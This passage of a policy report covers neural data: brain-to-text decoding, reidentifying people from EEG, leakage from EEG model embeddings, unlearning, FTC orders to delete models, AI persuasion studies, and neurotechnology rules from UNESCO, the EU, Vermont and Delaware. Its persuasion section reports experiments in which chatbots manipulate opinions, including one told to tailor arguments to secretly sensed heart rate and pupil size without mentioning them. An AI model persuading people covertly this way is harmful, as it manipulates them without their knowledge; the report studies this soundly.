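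In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) worked with four people who had electrodes in the motor cortex and had lost intelligible speech to a stroke or to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Three of them imagined saying sentences on cue while a decoder turned the signals into text in real time. The team trained the decoder on up to an hour of imagined sentences, together with earlier recordings of the same people trying to speak aloud. All three preferred imagining speech to trying to speak because it was less tiring.

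The team also tested whether a decoder could pick up inner speech when participants had not been told to produce any. Two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, with no instruction to use words, and the decoded numbers rose as they counted. When participants thought about a favourite food or a film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also recognised some inner speech, so an implant that helps a patient talk could reveal words she meant to keep private.

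Kunz and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a decoder to ignore inner speech, and they built another that starts working only after the user thinks of a keyword. The second decoder recognised the keyword more than 98 percent of the time, according to NINDS, the US neurology research institute.

Other implant users type by trying to move their fingers. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, says two participants used such a system at home after calibrating it with as few as 30 sentences. One of them reached 22 words a minute.

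The best results for decoding whole sentences without surgery come from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields with a room-sized scanner. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues recorded 35 volunteers as they typed sentences they had just memorised (*Brain-to-Text Decoding*, 2025). In June 2026 Meta presented a second version, trained on 22,000 sentences that nine people typed over ten hours each. It gets 61 percent of words right, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026). Both versions learn from real typing. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026), which sets up a contest in decoding speech from MEG, treats typing as a separate problem because patients who cannot move their fingers have no clear way to use a system that learns from it.

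Heard speech is harder to decode. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports 22.3 percent accuracy when a decoder processes several words together and 9.5 percent when it processes them one at a time. The decoder receives the time at which the listener heard each word, and timing alone can give clues to the words, so the higher figure may overstate what it learns from the brain. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* covers a much larger group of people, who either listened or read.

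The table gives the main results. Word error rates count words that are wrong, missing or added.

| Task | Recording | People | Vocabulary | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining sentences | Implant | 3 | 50 words | Word error rate of 14 to 33 percent |
| Imagining sentences | Implant | 2 | 125,000 words | Word error rate of 26 to 54 percent |
| Trying to type | Implant | 2 | Typed text | Word error rate of 1.6 percent for one user |
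| Typing memorised sentences | MEG | 35, with the EEG group | Typed text | 32 percent of characters wrong |
| Typing memorised sentences | EEG | 35, with the MEG group | Typed text | 67 percent of characters wrong |
| Hearing or reading words | EEG or MEG | 723 | 250 words | Right word among ten guesses up to 37 percent of the time (4 percent by chance) |

The EEG row is the most relevant to Dana's headband and the weakest of the typing results. EEG decoding improves with more data. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste cite a 2024 experiment in which a decoder trained on 175 hours of EEG identified almost half of 512 spoken phrases. But all these decoders depended on willing participants who listened, read, typed or imagined as asked. Estimating attention or fatigue takes much less cooperation, so for now a headband company is far more likely to detect Dana's tiredness than to decode her thoughts.

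Wristbands are already practical for entering text, with Kaifosh and Reardon reporting handwriting at 20.9 words a minute in 2025. Nita Farahany, a law scholar who chairs the Uniform Law Commission's study committee on mental privacy, told The Record that Mark Zuckerberg typed at perhaps 45 to 50 words a minute when he demonstrated Meta's band (*What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*). She credits part of the speed to AI that predicts the next word. Some of the text is therefore the software's prediction of what the wearer meant, which matters if anyone later treats it as a record of the wearer's intentions.

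### Recognising people in anonymous recordings

Researchers normally remove names from EEG recordings before sharing them. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, tested how much protection this gives. They used two public datasets, of 9 and 54 people, in which each person imagined movements in two separate sessions. They trained classifiers to recognise each person from the first session, then tested them on short stretches of the second. The best classifier was right 90.8 percent of the time on both datasets, compared with 11 and 2 percent by chance. When they pooled all the stretches from each person, the match was right for everyone in the smaller group and for 90.7 percent of the larger one.

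They also built a defence that reshapes each person's signals to look more like the group average. It cut the best attack to 15.6 and 9.9 percent, but a decoder's accuracy at identifying imagined movements also fell by 7.0 and 2.1 percentage points.

A match of this kind works only if the attacker already holds a labelled recording of the same person. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the main reason not to worry too much. The 26 experts rated 34 types of brain data and classed only unaltered MRI and CT head scans as identifiable, because software can rebuild the face and match it to photographs. They classed raw EEG as "distinctive", meaning it contains features unique to a person but nobody is likely to connect it with a name, since few public databases link brain recordings to known people.

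The experts' reasoning applies better to research archives than to companies. A headband maker holds thousands of recordings under customers' names, which gives it the reference set that an outsider lacks. Emotiv's claim that EEG alone cannot identify a user is therefore weakest when applied to Emotiv, or to anyone who obtains both its recordings and its account records.

### What a trained model gives away

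A company might share embeddings instead of recordings and present this as a privacy measure. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) tested whether embeddings from three EEG foundation models protect privacy. From the embeddings alone, a simple program could estimate the strength of a person's brain rhythms at different frequencies, even for people whose data it had never seen, and adding noise did not prevent this. Tai could also match embeddings to individuals, but only with a reference set of the same people.

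The leak revealed properties of the signal, such as the strength of its rhythms, and Tai does not claim to have inferred a diagnosis. A company that wanted to know about a customer's health could more easily adapt the model to that question, as El Ouahidi and colleagues did with the depression recordings.

The people in the training pool seem better protected than the users. Tai tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a recording was in the training data. The attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Tai did not recover raw recordings from the embeddings.

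There is stronger evidence that models leak other kinds of data. Language models can reproduce passages of their training text, and Tai cites a successful membership attack on models trained on heart recordings. Pernet and colleagues warn that AI systems that generate MRI images can memorise their training scans. Those scans show the brain's anatomy, not its activity, so they would not count as neural data under most of the statutes. EEG models may not leak in the same way, but few people have tried hard to make them do so.

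A general EEG encoder has a fair chance of counting as anonymous under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 if its developer tests it. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) describes a test that a small company could run. The company would train a model to recognise emotions, then train a second classifier to guess from the model's embeddings which of 15 people a recording came from. If the classifier is reliably right more than one time in 15, the model has kept information about identity.

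### Which companies train on their users

Meta, Neurable and Emotiv all leave open the option of training on users' recordings, whether through bug reports, product development or research. Apart from bug reports, Meta keeps the band's data on the device "for now", as Farahany notes, but that could change quickly. The three companies' statements don't make clear whether "research" or "new products" includes training a general model.

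Published papers give a different picture from the policies. *LaBraM at Scale*, whose team included Microsoft researchers, relied almost entirely on public datasets and added fewer than 30 hours of the team's own data. Companies could still be training on private data, since they have little reason to publish that work. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste add that none of the 30 companies in the Neurorights Foundation's audit adequately explained what a decoder can currently extract from neural data. Customers who opt in to training therefore know little about what they are agreeing to.

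The same team connected its EEG encoders to Qwen3, an open language model, and trained small parts added to it to classify brain signals. A company that did this with customers' recordings might have to disclose it in Connecticut, where the notice duty covers only large language models.

### What deletion reaches after training

Deleting Dana's recordings does not touch what her headband company's decoder learned from them, which is spread across millions of parameters.

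The surest remedy is to retrain the model without her data. That would be extremely expensive for a large language model, but EEG models are small. Shahi and colleagues retrained a 69-million-parameter version of REVE in 23.5 hours on 16 graphics processors. A headband company could plausibly retrain every few months and leave out everyone who had asked for deletion since the last run. The collection that Shahi and colleagues published lets a developer drop a whole study by changing a setting. A company would need to be able to do the same for individuals, which means recording whose data went into each model.

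Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result with less computing, by changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. In one method, which must be planned before training, the company divides its 10,000 contributors into, say, 20 groups of 500, trains a separate model on each group's data and combines the models' answers. If Dana leaves, the company retrains only her group's model. Splitting the data usually reduces accuracy somewhat, because each model learns from fewer people.

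A second method adjusts the parameters of the finished model to cancel her influence. It is faster but hard to verify, because there is no model trained without her to compare it with. Ordinary training is also partly random. When Shahi and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same data from different random starting points, it scored 0.324 and 0.337. Removing one person from a pool of thousands would probably change the score by much less than that difference.

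Muhaimin and Nagarajan describe earlier methods that make EEG recordings "identity-unlearnable" by altering them before release, so that a classifier cannot learn to recognise the people in them. These methods protect people from recognition but, unlike machine unlearning, do not remove anyone's data from an existing model.

Tai's membership results were weak, so unlearning might add little to Dana's privacy. Her stronger complaint is that the company still profits from data she has withdrawn, and perhaps never validly gave. US regulators have a remedy for cases where the data was never validly given.

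In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. The 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, is closer to Dana's situation. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had combined users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology that it offered to other businesses. The settlement required it to delete the models as well as the photos. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that its app had collected from children without their parents' consent.

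These cases did not involve neural data, but the commission could seek the same order against a headband company. The penalty is harsh because the company loses what it learned from every customer, including those who were happy to take part, so it deters better than a small fine.

Such an order binds only the company named in it, but developers of foundation models often publish them for anyone to download. If a court found that a hospital had shared its patients' EEG unlawfully, the developer might have to withdraw the model, but companies around the world could already have adapted their own copies. European regulators can also order the deletion of a model, and they face the same difficulty.

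The commission also needs a violation. If Dana's headband company promised never to train on her EEG but trained on it anyway, it could lose the whole decoder. If she agreed to the training and later changed her mind, the commission would probably have no case.

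## 2025 and 2026: persuasion and the UNESCO Recommendation

The importance of a rule against using brain data to persuade people depends on whether such persuasion works. Brain scans can help predict which messages will succeed, and AI systems can change people's opinions in conversation. Researchers have rarely combined the two, and experiments on tailoring an AI's arguments to the individual have had mixed results.

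### Predicting responses from brain recordings

Neuromarketing uses brain and body measurements to test advertisements and products. One of its better-known findings comes from a 2010 public health study, in which the neuroscientist Emily Falk and colleagues scanned 20 people with fMRI while they took in messages urging them to use sunscreen, then checked how much they used over the following week. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, explained about 23 percent of the variation in behaviour beyond what participants' stated attitudes and intentions explained.

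In 2015 Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues compared how well six methods of testing television advertisements, including questionnaires, eye tracking, EEG and fMRI, predicted the sales response when the advertisements ran. Of the newer methods, fMRI added the most predictive power beyond the questionnaires. That result is more useful to a large advertiser with access to a scanner than to the maker of an EEG headband. A more recent review, *Responsible Stimulus Selection in Neuromarketing*, still describes many of the industry's techniques as in their infancy, although it expects wireless EEG to make testing in everyday settings more efficient.

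Both studies used brain data from a few volunteers to learn about messages. A company could use such results to choose one advertisement for everyone. Timing an offer to Dana's own focus score is a different technique, for which the evidence on tailored AI persuasion is more relevant.

### Does tailoring make AI more persuasive?

The most quoted result comes from a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81.2 percent higher odds than a human opponent of moving the participant towards its side. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) presents this figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data, but the comparison was with human debaters, so the figure combines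 the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 had over people without it.

The largest experiments found much smaller gains. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers three studies with nearly 77,000 participants, and its team tried tailoring in three ways:

- They added the participant's initial opinion, and her written reasons for it, to the model's instructions.
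- They trained models on conversations, about half of which included details such as age, party and political knowledge.
- They trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies, with or without the participant's details.

Tailoring messages to each user added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, so a company that wanted to change minds would gain more from this training than from profiling each user.

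*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared generic charity appeals with appeals written for the recipient and appeals written for a different kind of person. The correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of the two studies, while the wrongly tailored appeals did worse than generic ones in both. This is a problem for tailoring messages with a consumer decoder, because a decoder that often mistakes concentration for boredom will often produce the wrong message.

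The whole field is young. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that passed its screening.

### A chatbot that reads the body

A small experiment from November 2026 comes closest to the scenario that worries regulators. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot through a virtual reality headset. Participants chose clear opinions of their own on subjects such as education and the cost of living, and the chatbot argued the opposite.

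Sensors in the headset measured heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. In the other half, it received neither the measurements nor the instructions. Participants did not know about this during their first two conversations, and the researchers told them before the third.

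While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all the conversations, their opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position, also on a seven-point scale, when it had the signals. Opinions moved towards its position in 53 percent of conversations with the signals and 26 percent of those without.

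With 24 people, the estimate for opinions is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about one point. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the signals from that of the instructions, because the chatbot always had both or neither. In a preliminary test, four judges looked for replies adapted to the user's emotion. They found them in nearly every case when the model had both, in 15 percent when it had only the instruction, and in 3 percent when it had only the data. This suggests the data affected the style of the replies, though the judges did not rate persuasiveness. The chatbot also asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and it may have sounded more convincing simply because it asserted more and asked less.

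After people were told about the sensing, the chatbot's advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that its influence on opinions also fell. If larger studies confirm this, a duty to inform people, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would make them rate the persuader lower without making them much harder to persuade. However, the conversations after disclosure always came last, so fatigue or familiarity could explain part of the change.

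None of these experiments gave an AI system live recordings of a person's brain. Persuasion tailored with such recordings is a plausible extension of the results, but the experiments did not test it. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) likewise discusses a hypothetical chatbot that changes its persuasive strategy when it infers a vulnerability.

The signals that did seem to work, heart rate and pupil size, are ones that the US definitions of neural data mostly leave out.

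### What data the UNESCO Recommendation covers

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, closed this gap on paper. Its General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in Samarkand on 11 November 2025, after two years of drafting and negotiation among its 194 member states. It took effect the next day, according to Smedley (2025), writing for the UK's national commission for UNESCO.

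A January 2026 brochure from the Canadian, German and UK Commissions for UNESCO sets out the Recommendation's main provisions. The Recommendation defines neural data as data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system. Colorado and California protect only measurements of its activity, so a scan of the brain's anatomy would count as neural data under UNESCO's definition but probably not under theirs.

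The Recommendation also covers indirect neural data and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. The brochure's examples include eye tracking and skin conductance. According to Horiuchi, governments should apply the same ethical principles to all three kinds of data under paragraph 17, and should consider treating all three as sensitive personal data under paragraph 85. The Recommendation would cover the headband, the signals in Wei's experiment and Dana's meeting software. It would probably cover the wristband too, since its muscle signals carry information about the activity of her nerves.

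The UNESCO Recommendation has the broadest scope of any instrument adopted by the end of 2025, but Horiuchi points out that it does not specify exactly what should trigger the rules, or separate the duties for collecting data, drawing a conclusion and acting on it. A government that copied paragraph 85 into a statute would have to decide, for instance, whether every chat message counts as data that allow an inference about mood.

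### Consent, marketing and nudging

Governments should require either explicit opt-in consent or another legal basis before anyone collects, processes, modifies or shares these data, except in life-threatening medical emergencies. A country could satisfy the legal basis option by passing a law that lets companies process brain data without consent. Devices with neural sensors, such as smart earbuds, should also have an opt-out that is easy to find and use.

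The rules on advertising are stricter. Paragraph 86 addresses targeted advertising without prior free and informed consent, and companies that make access to goods or services conditional on handing over the data. Such conditions commonly weaken consent. If Dana's headband withheld her focus score until she accepted advertising, her agreement would mean little.

Paragraph 140 covers the techniques closest to manipulation. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, by lawyers at Covington, lists four things it asks of governments:

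- to prohibit the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes;
- to restrict the use of neural data for nudging, which means steering people's choices without forbidding any option;
- to prohibit the use of neurotechnology for marketing during sleep;
- to make specific rules for neuromarketing.

The national commissions' brochure describes the same paragraph more mildly, as a call to address the ethical questions these techniques raise. It adds closed-loop environments to the list, in which a system repeatedly measures a person's response and adjusts to it. Marketing to people during sleep would not require exotic equipment, since some headbands already track sleep and some can stimulate the brain.

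### Work, children and AI

Employers should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding jointly with them. Each worker should then be free to opt in, and to opt out at any time. Employers should not use neural data, or other data that allow inferences about mental states, outside working hours or for purposes workers have not agreed to. They should not share the data outside the business without the worker's explicit approval and a legal basis.

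The Recommendation protects Dana less than EU law in one way and more in another. The AI Act bans inferring emotions at work even if she consents, whereas the Recommendation accepts her consent. But UNESCO's rules on data use would also cover her written messages, which the Commission excludes from the EU ban. The requirement of joint decisions is probably the most useful part, because a works council can usually refuse more safely than an individual employee.

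The Recommendation accepts medical uses of neurotechnology for children, and other well-justified, scientifically proven uses such as helping pupils with learning difficulties. Under it, healthy children should not use neurotechnology to improve their performance. The attention headsets in the European Data Protection Supervisor's fictitious school would be hard to defend under this rule. The Recommendation also calls on governments to protect children from compulsive use of brain-controlled games, and Inside Privacy mentions prohibitions on certain marketing techniques that use children's neural data.

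AI appears mostly in the provisions on recommender systems and closed loops, and training gets less attention. A company that reused Dana's recordings to train a new decoder would be processing them, so it would need her opt-in or another legal basis. The brochure does not list training as a purpose that needs separate consent, and it does not address the model that remains after she withdraws. Montana's act, by contrast, in effect requires separate consent for any use beyond a product's primary purpose. UNESCO has a separate Recommendation on the ethics of AI, from 2021.

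### Legal force, and the argument over consent

*Mind over machine* (UN News, 2025) describes a Recommendation as "non-binding guidance", so nobody can sue a company or a government for ignoring it. UNESCO's constitution requires members to submit each Recommendation to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done, but they may decide not to act on it. The United States, where Meta, Emotiv and Neurable are based, announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

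Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* criticises the Recommendation for containing no enforceable prohibitions and for emphasising informed consent when people often cannot understand or control what software infers from their brain signals. Wei's experiment adds to the criticism about consent, since even participants who knew about the sensing could not tell when a particular reply had drawn on it.

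Stanford Law School describes the UNESCO Recommendation as a shared baseline that encourages countries to change their own laws. According to Inside Privacy, regulators may also cite it as persuasive authority when they enforce existing laws such as the GDPR, and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act. UNESCO has also promised practical help, including a method for assessing a country's readiness.

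The criticism about enforcement is correct, but it would apply to any Recommendation, so it is an argument for a treaty. A treaty would have taken longer and might have attracted few of the countries where the companies are based. The criticism about consent is only partly right, because the bans on sleep marketing and manipulative recommender systems, the rule for healthy children and the requirement of joint decisions at work apply whether or not an individual agreed. The Recommendation relies mainly on consent for ordinary consumer uses, where people know least about what they are agreeing to.

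### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, a year after the vote in Samarkand. Neither the Parliament nor the Council has taken a position on it yet. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and put most of its rules into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission could then enforce some of them itself, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

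Article 10 would prohibit traders from designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar rule already binds online platforms, but Article 10 would apply to any trader with a website or app, including a headband company. An annex lists designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could extend the list without a new law.

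Unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation, Article 10 does not require significant harm. A €40 upgrade that appears whenever Dana's focus drops could therefore breach it. The company would answer that the offer is honest, its screen looks the same at any hour, and the rule covers the design of interfaces, not their timing. The word "operating" in the article supports Dana's reading, but a court might need to settle the point unless the Commission adds the practice to its list.

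Article 12 would ban advertisers from targeting people through profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health. For example, a company could not aim advertisements at customers who had told its app about their ADHD. A single focus score probably falls outside those categories, so Article 12 would not stop an offer based on tiredness alone. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal does not include it.

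Article 13, on personalised prices, is narrower still. It applies only if the profiling is reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The proposal defines vulnerability to include circumstances grave enough to impair someone's judgment, but an afternoon slump is unlikely to qualify.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) see significant advances in the proposal but want clearer drafting. They leave open whether it protects consumers well from AI agents and personalised prices, the two areas most relevant to a device that adapts to its wearer.

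### What the rules forbid, permit with consent and leave alone

No law in Chile, the EU or the four US states that had passed neural data laws by 2025 bans using that data for persuasion as such. The table compares the EU and state laws with what UNESCO recommends.

| Use | EU law | Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut | UNESCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI manipulation that causes significant harm | Forbidden | No specific ban | Ban on manipulative recommender systems that use neural data |
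| Advertisements based on political views inferred from brain signals | Forbidden | Mostly the same rules as for other uses of neural data | Prior consent |
| Offer in the headband's app, timed to a low focus score | Right to object; company probably needs consent | Consent in Connecticut, and in Colorado on the broad reading; opt-out in California; probably nothing in Montana | Prior consent |
| Chatbot that adapts its arguments to heart rate and pupil size | Legal basis under the GDPR; notice if it infers emotions | Outside the neural data rules; Colorado and Connecticut require consent for health inferences | Sensitive data; consent if used for targeted advertising |
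| Marketing during sleep | No specific rule | No specific rule | Ban |
| Advertisement tested on volunteers' brains, then shown to everyone | Protects only the volunteers | Protects only the volunteers | Specific rules on neuromarketing |

General consumer law, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair practices, could also reach some of these uses.

Data law is least suited to the practice in the table's last row, which also has the most evidence behind it. If a company scans 30 consenting volunteers and broadcasts the advertisement that moved them most, the millions who see it have contributed no data, so they have nothing to consent to, correct or delete. Only ordinary advertising rules protect them.

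## 2026: Vermont, Delaware and California reach purposes and inferences

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut mostly let customers decide what companies may do with their neural data. In 2026, Vermont, Delaware and California went further. From January 2027, Delaware will ban companies from selling neural data in nearly all cases, even with consent, and will treat some inferences about a person as sensitive data. From the same date, California will forbid employers to use AI to infer their employees' emotions. Vermont's new privacy act, which applies from January 2028, will let a company use neural data only if it has permission and needs the data for its stated purpose.

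### Vermont's list of rights

Vermont passed two laws on the subject within a month. The first, H.814, began as a substantive regulation of neurotechnology. According to *From Maple to Mind Taps*, an analysis by the US law firm Cooley, the bill as introduced would have set enforceable privacy standards for neural data. It would also have barred electronic devices from bypassing a person's conscious decision-making without consent. That rule would have applied directly to persuasion, which the four earlier states address only through consent and opt-outs.

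Legislators removed both rules before Governor Phil Scott signed the bill on 18 May 2026. What survives in the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) is a statement that each individual has the right to:

- mental and neural data privacy;
- freedom of thought;
- nondiscrimination in the development and use of neurotechnologies;
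- change a decision about neurotechnology, and choose how to change it;
- protection from neurotechnological interventions of the mind, and from unauthorised access to or manipulation of brain activity;
- protection from unauthorised alterations to mental functions "critical to personality".

Much of this resembles the proposals of 2017. The last right is close to Ienca and Andorno's right to psychological continuity, and the third is similar to the NeuroRights Initiative's protection from bias. But the act defines none of its terms, including "neurotechnology", places no duties on companies, and gives regulators no penalties to impose. A right to "mental" privacy could in principle cover Dana's meeting software, but she has no way to enforce it.

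Chile also started with a broad principle and left the details for later, but its principle is in the constitution, and Chileans can ask a court to protect a constitutional right directly, as Girardi did. H.814 is an ordinary statute with no such procedure. A Vermont judge might cite it when interpreting another law, but it probably has no greater legal effect.

In the operative part of H.814, legislators extended the state's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council from 2027 to 2030 and told it to report by 15 January 2027 on what protections Vermont needs for neurological rights and how to define the terms.

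### Consent plus necessity

Scott signed the second law, S.71, on 16 June, two years after vetoing a stricter privacy bill. The vetoed bill would have banned the sale of sensitive data and given consumers a limited right to sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* (2026), but S.71 does neither.

The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to consumer data privacy and online surveillance* (2026) defines neural data in the same words as Connecticut's law, as information from measuring the central nervous system. It therefore covers Dana's headband but almost certainly not her wristband. The act also excludes people acting as employees, so it does not cover her meeting software.

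A company must comply if it handles the sensitive data of at least 3,000 Vermonters in a year. That threshold is fairly high for a niche device, although Cooley presents it as a low bar that will cover young companies without any revenue. Vermont has only about 650,000 people, so a headband maker whose customers were spread evenly across the United States would need roughly one and a half million of them to reach the threshold. Connecticut has no minimum for sensitive data. Vermont's only rules without a size threshold concern health data, such as a ban on selling it without consent, and would apply to a small headband company that used EEG to flag ADHD.

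A company covered by Vermont's act may process neural data only if the customer has consented and the processing is "reasonably necessary in relation to the purposes" for which the company collected the data. Connecticut's rule is almost identical but refers to the purposes for which the company *processes* the data, a version Kim called close to circular. Vermont's wording lets a regulator compare a new use with the company's purposes at the time of collection, which are fixed.

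The change has less effect than it might, because the company still writes the list of purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore classes the rule as procedural, unlike Maryland's stricter rule.

It is also unclear whether a company can use old recordings for a new purpose by getting fresh consent. Suppose the headband maker asks Dana in 2029 whether it may use her 2028 recordings to build an anxiety decoder, and she agrees. Her agreement would be enough for ordinary data, but neural data must also meet the second condition, necessity, and an anxiety decoder is not necessary for training concentration. The company could reply that the act defines "collect" to include "accessing" data, so opening the old files with new permission counts as a new collection for a new purpose. The text gives that argument some support, but accepting it would leave the necessity condition with little effect.

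### Improving the headband company's own product

Cooley considers a company that uses neural data from its focus-training app to make the app more accurate. It finds a credible argument that this use is reasonably necessary, since better software is part of what the customer signed up for, but notes that the act does not settle the question. It thinks the customer's consent to the original collection would not by itself allow the company to use the data to develop entirely new product lines or to train other companies' models.

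That analysis leaves out an exception near the end of the act, under which none of the act's obligations restrict a company from using data internally to "develop, improve, or repair products, services, or technology". Connecticut has the same exemption, and in both states it probably covers building an anxiety decoder in house as well as improving a focus score. The company would need neither consent nor a link to the original purpose, so the act's main safeguard would not apply to the most common kind of AI training.

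The company still has to prove that it qualifies for the exception, and that the processing is reasonably necessary, proportionate and limited to what the research requires. It must also take reasonable measures to protect the data. But the processing is now judged against the needs of the research, not the service that Dana bought. A regulator could still ask why the company needs named recordings, why it keeps them for years, or why public EEG collections would not be enough.

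The exception also weakens Dana's right to withdraw consent. Normally, the company has to stop processing her recordings within 15 days after she withdraws it. Read literally, the exception lifts that duty too, because it applies to every obligation in the act. The company could refuse a deletion request on the same basis, since the exception expressly lets it "retain" data for internal research.

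### Selling recordings to an AI developer

Now suppose that an AI developer offers to buy the headband company's customer recordings for a general EEG model. The exception no longer applies because the use is not internal. The company needs Dana's consent to the sale, and agreement to general terms of use does not count. The sale is also a form of processing, so it must be reasonably necessary for the purposes of collection. Training Dana's attention does not require selling her recordings.

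The company might try to avoid this restriction by telling customers from the start that it collects EEG partly to license it to AI developers. Cooley treats this as a much harder question than product improvement and advises companies to get legal advice first. The act offers some protection because it defines consent as specific and informed agreement. A company that asked a separate, clearly worded question and got a yes could probably sell the data. Most customers would presumably decline unless the company paid them or gave them a discount.

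There are other ways for the recordings to reach an outside developer:

- **As a contractor.** Giving data to a firm that processes them on the company's instructions is not a sale. The headband company can therefore hire the developer to build its decoder. If the developer also keeps the recordings for its own general model, it is deciding the purpose itself and loses its status as a contractor.
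- **Without names.** The act does not cover deidentified data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person or use to infer information about her. The seller must publicly promise not to reidentify the data and must bind the buyer by contract. EEG is a doubtful candidate, at least where the buyer already holds named recordings of the same people.
- **In a merger or bankruptcy.** As in Connecticut, the buyer of a failed headband company can take over its recordings without a separate consent to the sale.

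Dana can ask the company for a list of the third parties that bought her data. If the company does not keep one for each customer, it can give her a list of everyone it sells personal data to.

Vermont also amended its law on data brokers, firms that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. From January 2027, brokers must state in a public register whether they have sold consumers' data to a developer of generative AI, or shared it with one, in the past year. The headband company deals directly with Dana, so it is not a broker for the recordings it makes of her, but a firm that bought the recordings and resold them would be one.

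### What Vermont companies must disclose about training

S.71 copies Connecticut's requirement that a privacy notice state whether the company collects, uses or sells personal data "for the purpose of training large language models". *Vermont Becomes 24th State to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026), by the US law firm Koley Jessen, describes the duty as covering large language models "or artificial intelligence". The act does not contain that last phrase, so the duty, like Connecticut's, does not cover training focus decoders. But the company would have to disclose selling recordings to a developer that it knew would use them to train a large language model.

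The act's data protection assessments are more likely to reveal training. A company must write one for any processing of sensitive data, weighing the benefits against the risks to consumers and considering what consumers would reasonably expect. The attorney general can demand the assessment during an investigation, but the public cannot.

Only the attorney general can enforce S.71. Through June 2029, the office must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation the office considers fixable. Legislators added an unusual warning that they may let consumers sue if the state does not fund the attorney general's work.

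The act also indirectly restricts offers timed to a low focus score. Its opt-out from targeted advertising does not cover advertisements based on a customer's activity in the company's own app. But timing an offer this way uses neural data, so the company needs consent, and the use must be reasonably necessary for a purpose the company named when it recorded the EEG. A company that named only focus training would have trouble showing that.

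### Delaware adds neural data and inferences

Governor Matt Meyer signed HB 380, which amends Delaware's 2023 general privacy act, on 2 September 2026. According to the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), the bill's main aim is to bring the act closer to other states' laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*, the act will apply to anyone who handles the personal data of 10,000 Delaware consumers, down from 35,000. (The legislature's summary gives 15,000, apparently from an earlier version of the bill.) For firms that earn more than 20 percent of their revenue from selling personal data, the threshold is 5,000. All personal data count towards these totals, so a company's website visitors may bring it under the act even if few of them own a brain-sensing headband.

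Delaware adds neural data to its list of sensitive data, which a company may process only with consent and only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purposes it has disclosed. The law also covers inferences, which is less usual. According to the state's announcement, *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (Delaware News, 2026), a conclusion that a company draws from other data counts as sensitive when the company uses it "to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. Colorado has had a similar rule since 2023, but in the attorney general's regulations rather than the statute.

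### Is a mood inferred from a voice covered?

Suppose an app infers from Dana's voice that she is irritated. The rule on inferences covers this only if the inference reveals something on Delaware's list. The list includes health conditions and treatment, national origin, immigration status, pregnancy and transgender status, but not moods.

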